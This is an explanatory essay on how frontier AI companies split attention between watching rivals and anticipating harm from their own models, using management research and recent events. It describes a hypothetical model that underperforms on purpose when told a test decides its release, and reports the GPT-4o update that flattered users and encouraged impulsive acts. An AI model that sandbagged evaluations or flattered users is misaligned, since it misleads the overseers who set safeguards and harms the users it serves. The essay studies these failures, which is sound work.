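# Competitive Intelligence and Risk Anticipation in Frontier AI Companies

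## How companies watch the world around them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Like other firms, they track what their competitors build, charge and plan. They also try to foresee what harm their own systems could do, because some of that harm, such as from an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon, would fall on people who never bought the product. Both kinds of work need skilled staff and the attention of the same few executives, which raises the question of whether watching rivals leaves a company less able to foresee harm. Most of the terms for discussing this question come from management research that predates the present AI industry.

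The broadest term in that research is environmental scanning. Choo (2001), in *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning*, defined it as acquiring and using information about an organization's surroundings that helps managers plan. It ranges from formal market studies to chance remarks at lunch, and covers customers, competitors, suppliers, technology and politics, among other subjects. OpenAI has a Strategic Intelligence & Analysis team for this work, which monitors and forecasts real-world abuse, geopolitical risks and strategic threats, according to the company's job advertisement *Frontier AI Risks Lead*. Choo summarized earlier studies as showing that businesses concentrate on the market-related parts of their environment, so it would not be surprising if an AI company also paid more attention to customers and competitors.

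Competitive intelligence is the part of scanning that deals with rivals. It involves gathering and analyzing information about their products, plans, staff and finances. *Competitive intelligence* (Madureira, Popovič and Castelli, 2021) collected 816 definitions of the term from 412 publications and found no consensus, though it described the ultimate goal as the survival of the organization through better performance. OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of Competitive Intelligence* sought someone to turn market news into advice on products, sales and executive decisions, and to show where OpenAI is ahead of its rivals and where it is exposed. A second OpenAI advertisement, *Competitive Intelligence Lead*, is for a senior analyst under that person. Anthropic's *Finance & Strategy, Product Intelligence* sought someone on the finance team to track the AI market and inform the people who make strategic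 and financial decisions. These advertisements show what the companies wanted to hire for, but not how many people do the work or whether executives listen to them.

Corporate foresight looks further ahead. Vecchiato (2014), in *Creating value through foresight*, defined it as the techniques, practices and processes that organizations use to detect external changes, explore how they may develop, and define responses. A forecaster might state that smartphone sales will reach 1.5 billion in a given year, whereas a foresight team prepares for several possible futures because it assumes that the firm's own choices help decide which one arrives. Rohrbeck (2011), in *Corporate Foresight*, treated foresight as an ability of the firm that can exist without any dedicated process, so a company with no foresight unit may still have it. One example in AI is an OpenAI advertisement on the job board Teal,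 *AI Emerging Risks Analyst*, which lists knowledge of horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change), scenario planning and tabletop exercises among the requirements.

OpenAI also wanted that analyst to be able to "identify weak signals". A weak signal is early, incomplete information about a change whose meaning is still unclear. The strategy scholar Igor Ansoff took up the idea after the oil crisis of the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms caught by the crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems, so a lack of such systems could not explain the surprise. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (2021), van Veen and Ortt compared 68 later definitions and concluded that a signal is weak when it lies far from the perceiver's frame of reference, the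 beliefs and knowledge that person uses to interpret the world. Their example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who saw the launch of the iPhone in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know of the subscription model that would make it popular.

OpenAI received a weak signal in April 2025, when some expert testers reported before the release of a GPT-4o update that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it within days because the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

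Risk anticipation is the effort to identify harm from a company's own technology before it occurs, including kinds of harm that no one has listed yet. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a "head of preparedness" to do this, at $555,000 a year plus equity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties include building threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm with a system), testing what models can do, and leading the execution of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That document is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which safeguards each model capability requires and who decides. Such frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must use stronger safeguards. A framework helps most with dangers that someone has already identified. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy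 for some time before April 2025, but the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

### An odd test result, from first notice to decision

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) divides corporate foresight into three steps: perceiving, prospecting and probing. To see how they connect, suppose an AI company is three weeks from releasing a model. A tester has run 400 coding tasks, and half of the instructions happened to include a sentence stating that the results would decide whether the company releases the model. The model failed 31 of the 200 tasks with that sentence and 18 of the 200 without it.

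Perceiving covers the practices by which a firm picks up signs of change, preferably before anyone else does. In the invented case, the overall pass rate is 88 percent, about what the team expected, so a colleague who read only the summary would miss the gap. The tester finds it because she has time to go through individual records. The gap is a weak signal, since chance alone would produce one this large about one time in twenty even if the sentence had no effect.

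In the prospecting step, people work out what the signal could mean and how they might respond, using tools such as analogies and scenarios. The team writes down three possible explanations for the gap. It may be luck, the longer instructions may confuse the model, or the model may do worse on purpose when it has information that a test matters. The third would be serious because the company's tests for dangerous abilities would then understate what the model can do, and a model above a capability threshold might pass as below it. Rohrbeck and Kum also place the search for tipping points in this step, so the team agrees in advance how large a gap would justify a delay.

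In probing, a firm moves from thinking to experiment. For the firms that Rohrbeck and Kum had in mind, this meant prototypes, consumer tests or new ventures, run by units with a mandate to act. The invented team runs 4,000 more tasks, half with the original sentence and half with a harmless sentence of the same length. The model fails 15 percent of the tasks with the original sentence and 9 percent of the others. Chance and sentence length no longer explain the gap, though the team has not shown that the model fails on purpose. The head of testing takes the result to the executive who holds stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a model's training, internal use or release. She can keep the release date, wait for more tests, or release the model with the safeguards that a more dangerous model would need. Her decision completes the process, provided that she receives the result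 before the model is released.

Rohrbeck and Kum scored each of the three steps from one to four and rated each firm by its lowest score, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A company with excellent tests but nobody able to act on them therefore scores as low as one that acts readily but tests nothing. Of the 83 large European firms in their 2008 survey, 71 percent reached only the two lower levels. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong, and the company considered holding the update back. It released the update because it judged that the favourable user data outweighed the testers' impressions. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

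### Harm to the firm and harm to others

The invented case differs from classic foresight because the danger is not mainly to the company. Rohrbeck and Kum defined corporate foresight as practices that let firms reach a superior position in future markets. In an article from the business school EDHEC, Rohrbeck said it is "all about uncovering the future of the company."

Rohrbeck and Kum judged corporate foresight by its financial results. They rated how well each firm's foresight in 2008 matched the complexity and volatility of its surroundings, then looked up its finances in 2015. The well-matched firms had an average profitability of 16 percent, against an industry average of 12, and their market value had grown by 75 percent, against 25 percent for the whole sample. The successful moves they recorded included an entry into sugar-free chocolate and new infotainment features for cars. The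 samples were small (70 firms for profit, 42 for market value), and the researchers treated any difference above 15 percent as significant. The study also didn't measure what happens to people outside the firm, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, so a cigarette maker that foresaw stricter laws and moved its sales to countries without them could score very well.

Classic foresight starts with a change outside the firm and examines how it might affect the firm. Vecchiato, following an earlier scholar, used the term "effect uncertainty" for managers' inability to predict how external changes will affect their organization. Risk anticipation starts instead with a change the firm itself is making and follows the effects outward. A firm that misreads its market finds out when it loses sales, but a firm that overlooks harm to strangers may find out late or never, especially if the harm is thinly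 spread or hard to trace to its source.

The two interests overlap through lawsuits, regulation and customers who leave. The sycophancy problem was visible in user feedback and internal signals within two days, and OpenAI had both commercial and moral reasons to fix it. Cases where a company could do serious damage without such a quick and public correction are more worrying. Foresight research is a reasonable guide to how firms notice, interpret and act on signals. It gives almost no support to the idea that a firm with good foresight will protect anyone else, since the firm could direct nearly all of that foresight at its competitors.

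### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out occurs when increased attention to rivals causes a company to do less to anticipate risk. Suppose a company has 30 people who study rivals and 15 who study risk. This imbalance may be bad, but the numbers alone do not show that one group is small because the other is large. If the company had 5 people on rivals and 10 on risk a year earlier, risk work has shrunk from two thirds of the total to one third, even though it gained five people. Whether anything was lost depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If a competitor had not alarmed its executives, it might have hired 15 more risk staff, or none.

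Much of the public evidence about AI companies shows an imbalance at most. Epoch AI, a research group, has inferred the companies' commercial priorities from their job openings, counting, for instance, ten roles at OpenAI for improving its coding tool Codex. Such counts are weak evidence of motives. Staff moves are more suggestive. Less than a year after OpenAI announced its preparedness team in 2023, it moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. This shifted a senior person from risk to capability work, but showing that competition crowded out risk work would require evidence that pressure from rivals was the reason for the move.

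Risks could also get less attention simply because their signs are harder to interpret, which would be true even in a company with no competitors. When a rival releases a model, any manager can understand the date, price and test scores, but the first sign of a harm that has never happened may be an odd result in a log. Competition does give companies a motive to cut risk work, but a motive isn't evidence that they have done so, and researchers would still need to rule out other explanations.

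Good evidence would establish the order of events, connect them through documents or witnesses, and compare the outcome with a similar period or team that faced no such pressure. In Rohrbeck and Kum's study, the most profitable firms in 2008 were on average less well prepared that year than the least profitable. Good preparation was associated with later success only in the comparison across seven years. A single year's figures from an AI company could be just as misleading.

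Attention to rivals can also raise attention to risk, an effect known as crowding in. OpenAI, in an advertisement for an analyst of risks from AI agents, listed competitor products among the inputs for setting risk priorities. Another copy of the *Frontier AI Risks Lead* advertisement combines "competitive benchmarking" and horizon scanning in one job. If a rival's system fails in a new way, the people who study that system may be the first to see that their own company's system could fail the same way.

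Crowding out can displace three different things, and each leaves different traces. The loss of time and staff is the easiest to observe. If a competitor releases a strong model in the week the tester finds her gap, the company might reassign her to help match it, and nobody would run the 4,000 tasks. Rosters and test logs would record the change.

The company could instead leave her in place and give the head of product sole authority over release dates for the length of the emergency. The experiment would go ahead, but its finding would only be advice, which he could ignore. Counting safety staff would not reveal this change. An observer would have to compare who could block a release before and after the rival's launch.

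A company can start to interpret safety findings differently even if its staff and rules stay the same. The executive with stop authority looks at the 15 and 9 percent, thinks of the competitor's launch, and decides that the model is merely sensitive to wording. A month earlier, she would have taken the same figures as a reason to wait. If van Veen and Ortt are right that a signal is weaker the further it is from the observer's frame of reference, then focusing on rivals' products would make the safety finding a weaker signal for her, even though the data hasn't changed. This is an inference, since their review did not test it. This kind of crowding out would also be the hardest to prove, because her reading might be sincere and even correct. It would be telling if the company demanded more proof of danger after the rival's launch than it had before.

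## When attention to competitors displaces attention to risk

A manager can neglect risk without deciding to. Her meetings may leave no time for it, her bonus may depend on something else, or responding to rivals may bring such quick results that she keeps postponing slower work. Management scholars and economists studied these causes long before the current AI industry existed. Their theories give good reasons to expect that attention to competitors will displace attention to risk in AI companies. Experiments and field studies provide less support, and none of those described here took place inside an AI company.

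### Limited attention and the structure of the firm

People can attend to only a few things at once, so every organization leaves most of what happens around it unexamined. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a firm does therefore depends on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. His definition of attention covers noticing, interpreting and spending time on both issues, such as problems and threats, and answers, which are the projects and procedures a firm could use to respond.

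In Ocasio's attention-based view, what managers do depends on the issues and answers they focus on, and that focus depends on the situation, such as a particular meeting or report. The firm's rules, resources and relationships in turn shape the situation. To show how much situations matter, Ocasio cited field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered least when exactly one piece of litter lay on the ground. Their values were presumably much the same in each condition, but the lone piece apparently reminded them of the norm against littering.

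Meetings can have a similar effect inside a firm, since their place, length and agenda influence which issues come up. Suppose an AI company holds an hour-long release meeting every week, with news about rivals first and findings about risk last. If a competitor launches a model and the first item takes fifty minutes, the risk findings are postponed for a week, even though nobody decided that the launch matters more. A chief executive can shift attention in the same way without being in the room. Ocasio pointed out that powerful people influence what a committee attends to even when they aren't members.

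Firms also develop what he called rules of competition, which are beliefs about which competitors matter, what firms compete on and how to respond. In his example, Microsoft's head, Bill Gates, believed in 1995 that the company's biggest challenge was to become the first in its industry to get through successive shifts in the dominant technology. IBM had misjudged the personal computer, and Microsoft's leaders did not want to repeat the mistake. They therefore saw the early lead of Netscape, a newcomer in internet software, as the likely start of the next shift, and moved much of Microsoft's strategic and development effort to the internet. If the leaders of an AI company believe that the first firm to reach some level of capability will win everything, they will probably treat each rival release with the same urgency.

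Competitors also draw attention more easily than risks because they are easier to respond to. According to Ocasio, firms tend to favour answers that their existing resources and routines support. When a competitor launches a product, managers know how to cut a price, add a feature or bring a release forward. They often have no ready response to a new kind of harm, which makes it easy to postpone dealing with it.

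Ocasio proposed the attention-based view as a framework and did not test it. It implies that an executive who spends more time on rivals must spend less on something else, but not necessarily on risk. She might cut back on recruitment or give up her weekends instead. A risk item at the top of the agenda could stay there however many products rivals launch. The theory is most useful for deciding what to examine, namely the agendas, the people in the room and the beliefs they share about how their industry works.

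### Rewards for what can be measured

Even a manager with time for both tasks may neglect one because the company rewards the other. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that when a person has several tasks, a strong reward for one draws attention and effort away from any other that competes for the same time. Their opening example was a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

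Holmström and Milgrom concluded that rewarding one activity becomes less desirable as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage. They used this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, though delays can badly disrupt a household. The homeowner can measure the delay but not the builder's attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would make the builder neglect detail. The argument assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which seems fair for builders, teachers and many safety researchers.

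An AI company can measure its work against rivals by launch dates, benchmark scores and market share. When risk anticipation succeeds, the harm does not happen, so there is no similar result to measure. The company can count tests and reports instead, but then it rewards people for producing them, whether or not they find anything important.

A simplified version of the model shows how large the effect could be. A manager puts effort r into rivals and effort s into risk. She gets a reward of a for each unit of work on rivals and b for each unit of work on risk. A reward can be money, promotion or her own sense that the work matters. Her effort costs her (r² + s²)/2 + k·r·s, so she chooses r and s to maximize

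a·r + b·s − (r² + s²)/2 − k·r·s.

The squared terms make each extra unit of a task more tiring than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, work on rivals makes work on risk more costly, and if k is negative, it makes it cheaper. She adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its cost, which gives two conditions:

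a = r + k·s and b = s + k·r.

Solving them together gives her effort on risk:

s = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²).

The table shows what happens when b stays at 1 and the reward for work on rivals rises from 1 to 1.6.

| k | Reward for work on rivals (a) | Effort on rivals (r) | Effort on risk (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.47 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
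| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

When k is 0.5, her effort on risk falls by 60 percent although nobody has reduced the reward for it. Her total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.73, so she would look busier than before. If a reached 2, she would stop anticipating risk altogether. When k is −0.5, the same rise in a increases her effort on risk from 2 to 2.4, which is crowding in. (The rows for −0.5 start higher because a negative k makes all her work cheaper, so only the changes are worth comparing.)

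The company can offset the effect by raising b. With k at 0.5, it would have to raise b from 1 to 1.3 to keep her effort on risk at 0.67. In general, her effort on risk falls unless the reward for it rises by at least k times as much as the reward for work on rivals. This is hard to do if the company has no good measure of risk work.

Several features of an AI company would make k positive. The engineers who could test a model for dangerous abilities are often the same people who could help it match a rival's feature. Both jobs may need the same scarce computing time and may be due before the same release. An hour that executives spend on a competitor's launch also leaves them an hour less for anything else.

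Other features would make k negative. A team that has built tests to compare its model with a rival's can reuse them to look for dangerous behaviour. Rivals' failures can also point to dangers a company faces itself. If k is negative, it makes sense for OpenAI to combine competitive benchmarking and horizon scanning in one job.

The sign of k could also change with workload. An analyst with spare time can check her own company's systems for a failure that a rival has had. She can't do that during a competitive alarm, when her company urgently reassigns staff or changes priorities in response to a rival. If k turns positive just when a rises, a model with a fixed k will understate the loss.

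So far we have taken the company's rewards as given. Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the best reward for the company to choose when it can't measure the second task at all. In the simplified model, with exact measurement of the work on rivals, the best a equals the value of that work to the company minus k times the value of risk work. Suppose k is 0.5, a unit of work on rivals is worth 2 to the company, and a unit of risk work is worth 1. Suppose also that the manager's b is 1, all of it from her own concern about risk. The best a is then 1.5, and her effort on risk is 0.33. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders and the company values risk work at only 0.2, the best a rises to 1.9 and her effort on risk falls to 0.07. The company is serving its own interests here, so better management would not fix the displacement. Liability or regulation might, by making the company bear more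 of the harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the remaining tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first person. An AI company with a separate risk team partly follows this advice. The team's members no longer have to divide their attention between competitors and risk, but the executives above them still do.

### Why prevention loses to fast feedback

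The two-task model covers a single period. Over time, neglect of risk can lead to further neglect, because people learn from the results they see, and the results of prevention are slow and hard to see.

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) argues that organizations learn by simplifying their experience and specializing in what works. This usually improves performance, but it also makes them overlook the distant future, effects far from their own activities, and failures. The worst harms from AI may lie years ahead and fall on people who never dealt with the company responsible. Organizations overlook failures because they fail less often as they get better at something, which leaves them with few failures to learn from and makes them more confident. They are then likely to overrate their chances of success in areas where they have no experience. If an AI company has released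 ten models without a disaster, what it learned from them may not apply to an eleventh with abilities the others lacked.

Specialization also reinforces itself, since firms do more of what they are good at and get better at it. Ford became so efficient at producing the Model T that it had to close its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. A company that often rushes to match its rivals will become good at rushing and worse at work it does less often.

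Levinthal and March described a timing problem that closely fits risk anticipation. An organization can't easily tell which knowledge to acquire before it needs it, and once the need is clear, there may be no time left to acquire it. Safety researchers who study a danger that hasn't appeared yet will therefore always have trouble justifying their budget, even when they are right about the danger.

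In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) examined how this happens from week to week. Over about a decade, they carried out more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, oil and telecommunications to find out why so many programmes to improve working methods failed even though the methods were sound.

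They described a process as having two inputs: the time people spend working and the capability of the process, or how much each hour produces. Capability accumulates through maintenance, training and the removal of root causes, and it erodes if neglected. When output falls short of the target, managers can make people work harder, which helps immediately, or invest in capability, which helps later. The delay is a few months for a simple process such as running machines in a workshop, and it can be several years for product development.

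Most managers under pressure had people work harder, and once people had no spare hours left, they took the extra time from maintenance and improvement. Output rose at first because capability takes time to decline. Repenning and Sterman called this interval a "grace period". When capability fell, output fell short again and pressure increased, so people cut maintenance further. A manager at an electronics plant told them that supervisors spent all their time keeping the line running and never got to the causes of the defects.

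An invented example shows why the trap is hard for the people in it to see. A team works 40 hours a week, with 8 spent on upkeep and 32 on production, and makes one unit per production hour. The manager then moves all 40 hours to production, and without upkeep, hourly output falls by 3 percent a week. Weekly output jumps from 32 units to 40 and stays above 32 through the eighth week. Total output since the change stays ahead of the old schedule through the sixteenth. The manager therefore sees a net gain for almost four months, and when it becomes a loss, she may blame the staff or the machines rather than her decision.

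If upkeep stands for risk work, the trap is worse in at least one respect. A factory manager eventually sees her output fall, but a company that stops updating its danger tests may see nothing until harm occurs, and with luck it may never see any. Managers can therefore infer little from an absence of incidents about whether they can still prevent them. Repenning and Sterman also noted that improvements wear out faster in organizations where products and people change quickly. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and a test built for one model may miss what the next can do.

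Each strong release by a competitor raises the target that executives set for their own staff, so a company can fall short even if its performance has not declined. This extends Repenning and Sterman's theory, which attributes the targets to senior managers and does not single out rivals as the cause.

The same process can run in the other direction, with better methods freeing up time for further improvement. In the successful cases, leaders explicitly assigned the freed time to that purpose. In most of the organizations studied, though, the cycle ran downwards and stopped the programmes before they got going.

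### What people do when they can see their rivals

A good test of displacement would give some managers more information about their rivals than other managers get, then measure how much risk work each group did. Each of the older studies provides part of this test.

In laboratory studies reported in *Competitor Orientation* (1996), J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy asked participants to choose between strategies for an imaginary company. When participants also saw the competitor's profits, more than 40 percent were willing to give up some of their own company's profit to beat or harm the competitor. Armstrong and Collopy then looked at 20 large American firms over several decades and found that those aiming for market share were less profitable than those aiming directly for profit.

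The laboratory result is relevant to AI companies because merely seeing a rival's results led people to give up profit for relative position. But that profit was the imaginary company's own and could be counted. The study can't show whether people would give up other people's safety even more readily, or hesitate because someone could get hurt. The comparison of 20 firms is weaker evidence, because firms that choose different goals probably differ in other ways too.

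*Crisis and the Content of Managerial Communications* (D'Aveni and MacMillan, 1990) compared senior managers' letters to shareholders at 57 bankrupt firms and 57 similar firms that survived. Leaders of the surviving firms paid more attention to customers and demand. Leaders of the failing firms ignored both during the crisis and wrote more about internal affairs, suppliers and creditors.

This supports the idea that people's attention narrows under pressure and that they can focus on the wrong things, but it does not show that rivals cause the narrowing. A firm close to bankruptcy also has to think about its creditors, so approaching failure may have changed what its leaders paid attention to. Letters to shareholders are also written to persuade, which makes them a doubtful guide to what leaders discuss in private, and the same would be true of an AI company's public statements.

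Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein came closest to measuring a loss of care. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and similar molecules and get most of the credit by publishing first. The Protein Data Bank, a public database, records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. Projects that looked more important attracted more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. Both patterns were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

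This last comparison matters because promising projects might simply be harder. If difficulty explained the whole drop in quality, the scientists under less pressure to publish first should have shown the same drop. AI companies, like the biologists, have skilled researchers and large rewards for being first, and outsiders can see a release date more easily than the care behind it. But Hill and Stein measured the quality of the product, which is closer to whether a model works well than to whether anyone has looked for unfamiliar dangers. Safety work that outsiders can't see should, if anything, be easier to cut than the quality of a structure that other scientists can check, though this is an inference from their result.

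### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose between speed and safety in a technological race. Economists and game theorists had already built formal models of such races, but there was little evidence about how people behave in them. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company in the race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

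In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

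The temptation was strong in a race of nine rounds, the expected length. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 percent, each can expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe rival wins by half a step and can expect about 99, because one Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10 percent. Each player therefore has a reason to take a small risk, even though both would be far better off if neither did.

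The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the shares were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, but the researchers added that group later and it had a different mix of nationalities. In regressions that accounted for such differences, its higher rate was not statistically significant.

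The researchers then explored the data and found that a rival's last choice was the best predictor of a participant's choice. In one regression, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. In the type of analysis they had planned, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After similar previous choices, participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the four main regressions that included race position. The significant effect appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, where each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. In two simpler regressions, leaders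 were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. Because this one barely significant result came from several analyses tried after the main hypotheses had failed, it justifies a new experiment but is too weak to rely on.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. Fernández Domingos and Han cautioned that their regressions show associations and do not isolate causes. The participants also risked only their own winnings, at most a few pounds, while the most serious risks from AI fall largely on other people.

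Another difference is that the players saw after each round whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe, while AI companies see each other's release dates and test scores but much less of each other's safety work. If the link between a player's choice and the rival's last choice is real, an AI company may assume the worst about a competitor whose precautions it can't observe, and respond to that. In that case, competitive intelligence that shows a rival taking care could also make a company more careful, since players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so.

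### Foresight, profit and too much foresight

Rohrbeck and Kum asked more broadly whether firms that were well prepared for the future in 2008 were doing better by 2015. They were, but the seven-year study has serious gaps as evidence of cause and effect.

The researchers invited 467 firms. Of the 135 that took part, 52 gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 83. Managers rated their own firm's foresight, so some ratings may be too high. The researchers compared each firm with its own industry but did not control for research spending, past performance or ownership, and they recommended that later studies do so.

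They also tracked how firms moved within their industries. Of the firms whose foresight matched their needs, 40 percent rose to a higher performance group and one firm (5 percent) fell. Among the others, 9 percent rose. But the best performers of 2008 had been less well prepared than the worst performers, so the well-prepared firms had more room to rise, and some weak firms would have recovered anyway. This could explain part of the upward movement, but not why well-prepared firms made up 63 percent of the top profit group in 2015 and 24 percent of the bottom group.

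To look for causes, the researchers examined individual firms. One was a carmaker that had global scouting teams and did well with new models for young drivers. The researchers chose these cases from firms that had already followed the predicted pattern, so the cases can show how foresight might help but can't test whether it does.

The study offers even less evidence about displacement, because it did not separate attention to rivals from attention to anything else. In the questionnaire, having many or unpredictable competitors counted towards a firm's need for foresight.

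Rohrbeck and Kum also warned that a firm can have too much foresight. They called firms "neurotic" if their foresight exceeded what their surroundings required, and 16 percent of the sample fell into this group. The worry is that managers absorbed in distant futures will neglect what is close at hand. By 2015, these firms' profitability was 37 percent below that of the well-matched firms, a shortfall similar to that of firms with slightly too little foresight. Their market value had fallen by 6 percent on average, the worst result of any group. However, only 42 firms had market data, so that average comes from about seven companies if neurotic firms were as common among those 42 as in the whole sample.

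The warning applies only loosely to AI companies. Rohrbeck and Kum rated a firm's foresight and its need for foresight on the same four-level scale. They set the need at the higher of two scores, complexity and volatility, and volatility included how hard it is to forecast the speed and direction of technological change. An AI company's need would very probably score four, the maximum, so its foresight could not exceed its need on this scale.

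An AI company could still use its foresight badly, for instance by writing scenarios about remote dangers while nobody checks the model it will release next week. It would need to move some of that effort to nearer risks, not reduce it. How much foresight is enough also depends on whose interests the company considers, since an amount that looks excessive to shareholders could still be too little for the people the technology might harm.

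## What frontier AI companies watch, and what competitive alarms displace

AI companies rarely explain how they divide their attention between rivals and risks. Outsiders have to rely on job advertisements, safety documents, the recollections of former staff and leaked memos. These sources give a fair picture of how information reaches a company but much less insight into what executives do with it, except when a chief executive declares an emergency and tells staff which work to drop.

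### Routine channels for rivals and for risks

A company can start testing a rival's model on the day it comes out. About two weeks after Google's November 2025 release of Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that a forthcoming OpenAI model beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*.

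Public leaderboards take even less effort to follow. Visitors to the website LM Arena put the same question to two models and pick the answer they prefer, and the site ranks the models by these choices. OpenAI followed the rankings closely, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The company also displayed ChatGPT's daily user numbers on internal dashboards and told staff about gains at town-hall meetings.

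Rivals' usage and revenue are harder to establish. Google's parent company announces Gemini's user numbers with its quarterly results, and research firms estimate website visits every month. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cited an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the business market had fallen to 27 percent, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo invests in Anthropic. So information about competitors can be unreliable too, even though new figures come out all the time.

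Companies also learn about rivals by losing staff to them. By December 2025, dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Social media is the fastest channel. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in a July 2025 blog post that the company paid a lot of attention to Twitter. If a post about OpenAI went viral, someone there would probably read and consider it. A friend of his joked that the company ran on "twitter vibes", though French-Owen added that it also analysed usage and growth in detail. Gizmodo described the organization in his account as running on secrets, internal messages and social media buzz. French-Owen can't have seen all of the company, which grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there, as Willison (2025) noted in *Reflections on OpenAI*.

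French-Owen also thought that OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders assumed. He wrote that many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less on theoretical ones such as AI systems that seek power. Most of the work was never published.

The best-known way companies look for risks is the dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Companies usually run these tests before a major release. They also use red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave with less of a script. Some testers come from outside the company. OpenAI says outside assessors give it extra protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects.

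A dangerous-capability test produces a score within days or weeks, much as a benchmark does, but it can take far longer to find out whether the score meant anything. A company that climbs a leaderboard and gains no users will notice within a month or two, but it may take years to discover that a weapons test its model passed was too easy, or it may never find out.

Misuse investigators look for customers who use a model for fraud, hacking or propaganda. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on its coding tool. It investigated for about ten days and described the campaign publicly in November. The response was fast, but it began after the campaign was already under way.

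Incident reports come from users, families, journalists and lawyers. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. These emails were among the first signs that the chatbot was destabilizing some users. The underlying model, GPT-4o, had become the default in May 2024 and quickly topped the LM Arena leaderboard. OpenAI therefore learned that people liked the model about ten months before it got these emails, although it updated the model in between, and the harmful behaviour may have appeared only in a later version. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering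 them, but this deadline doesn't make developers discover incidents sooner.

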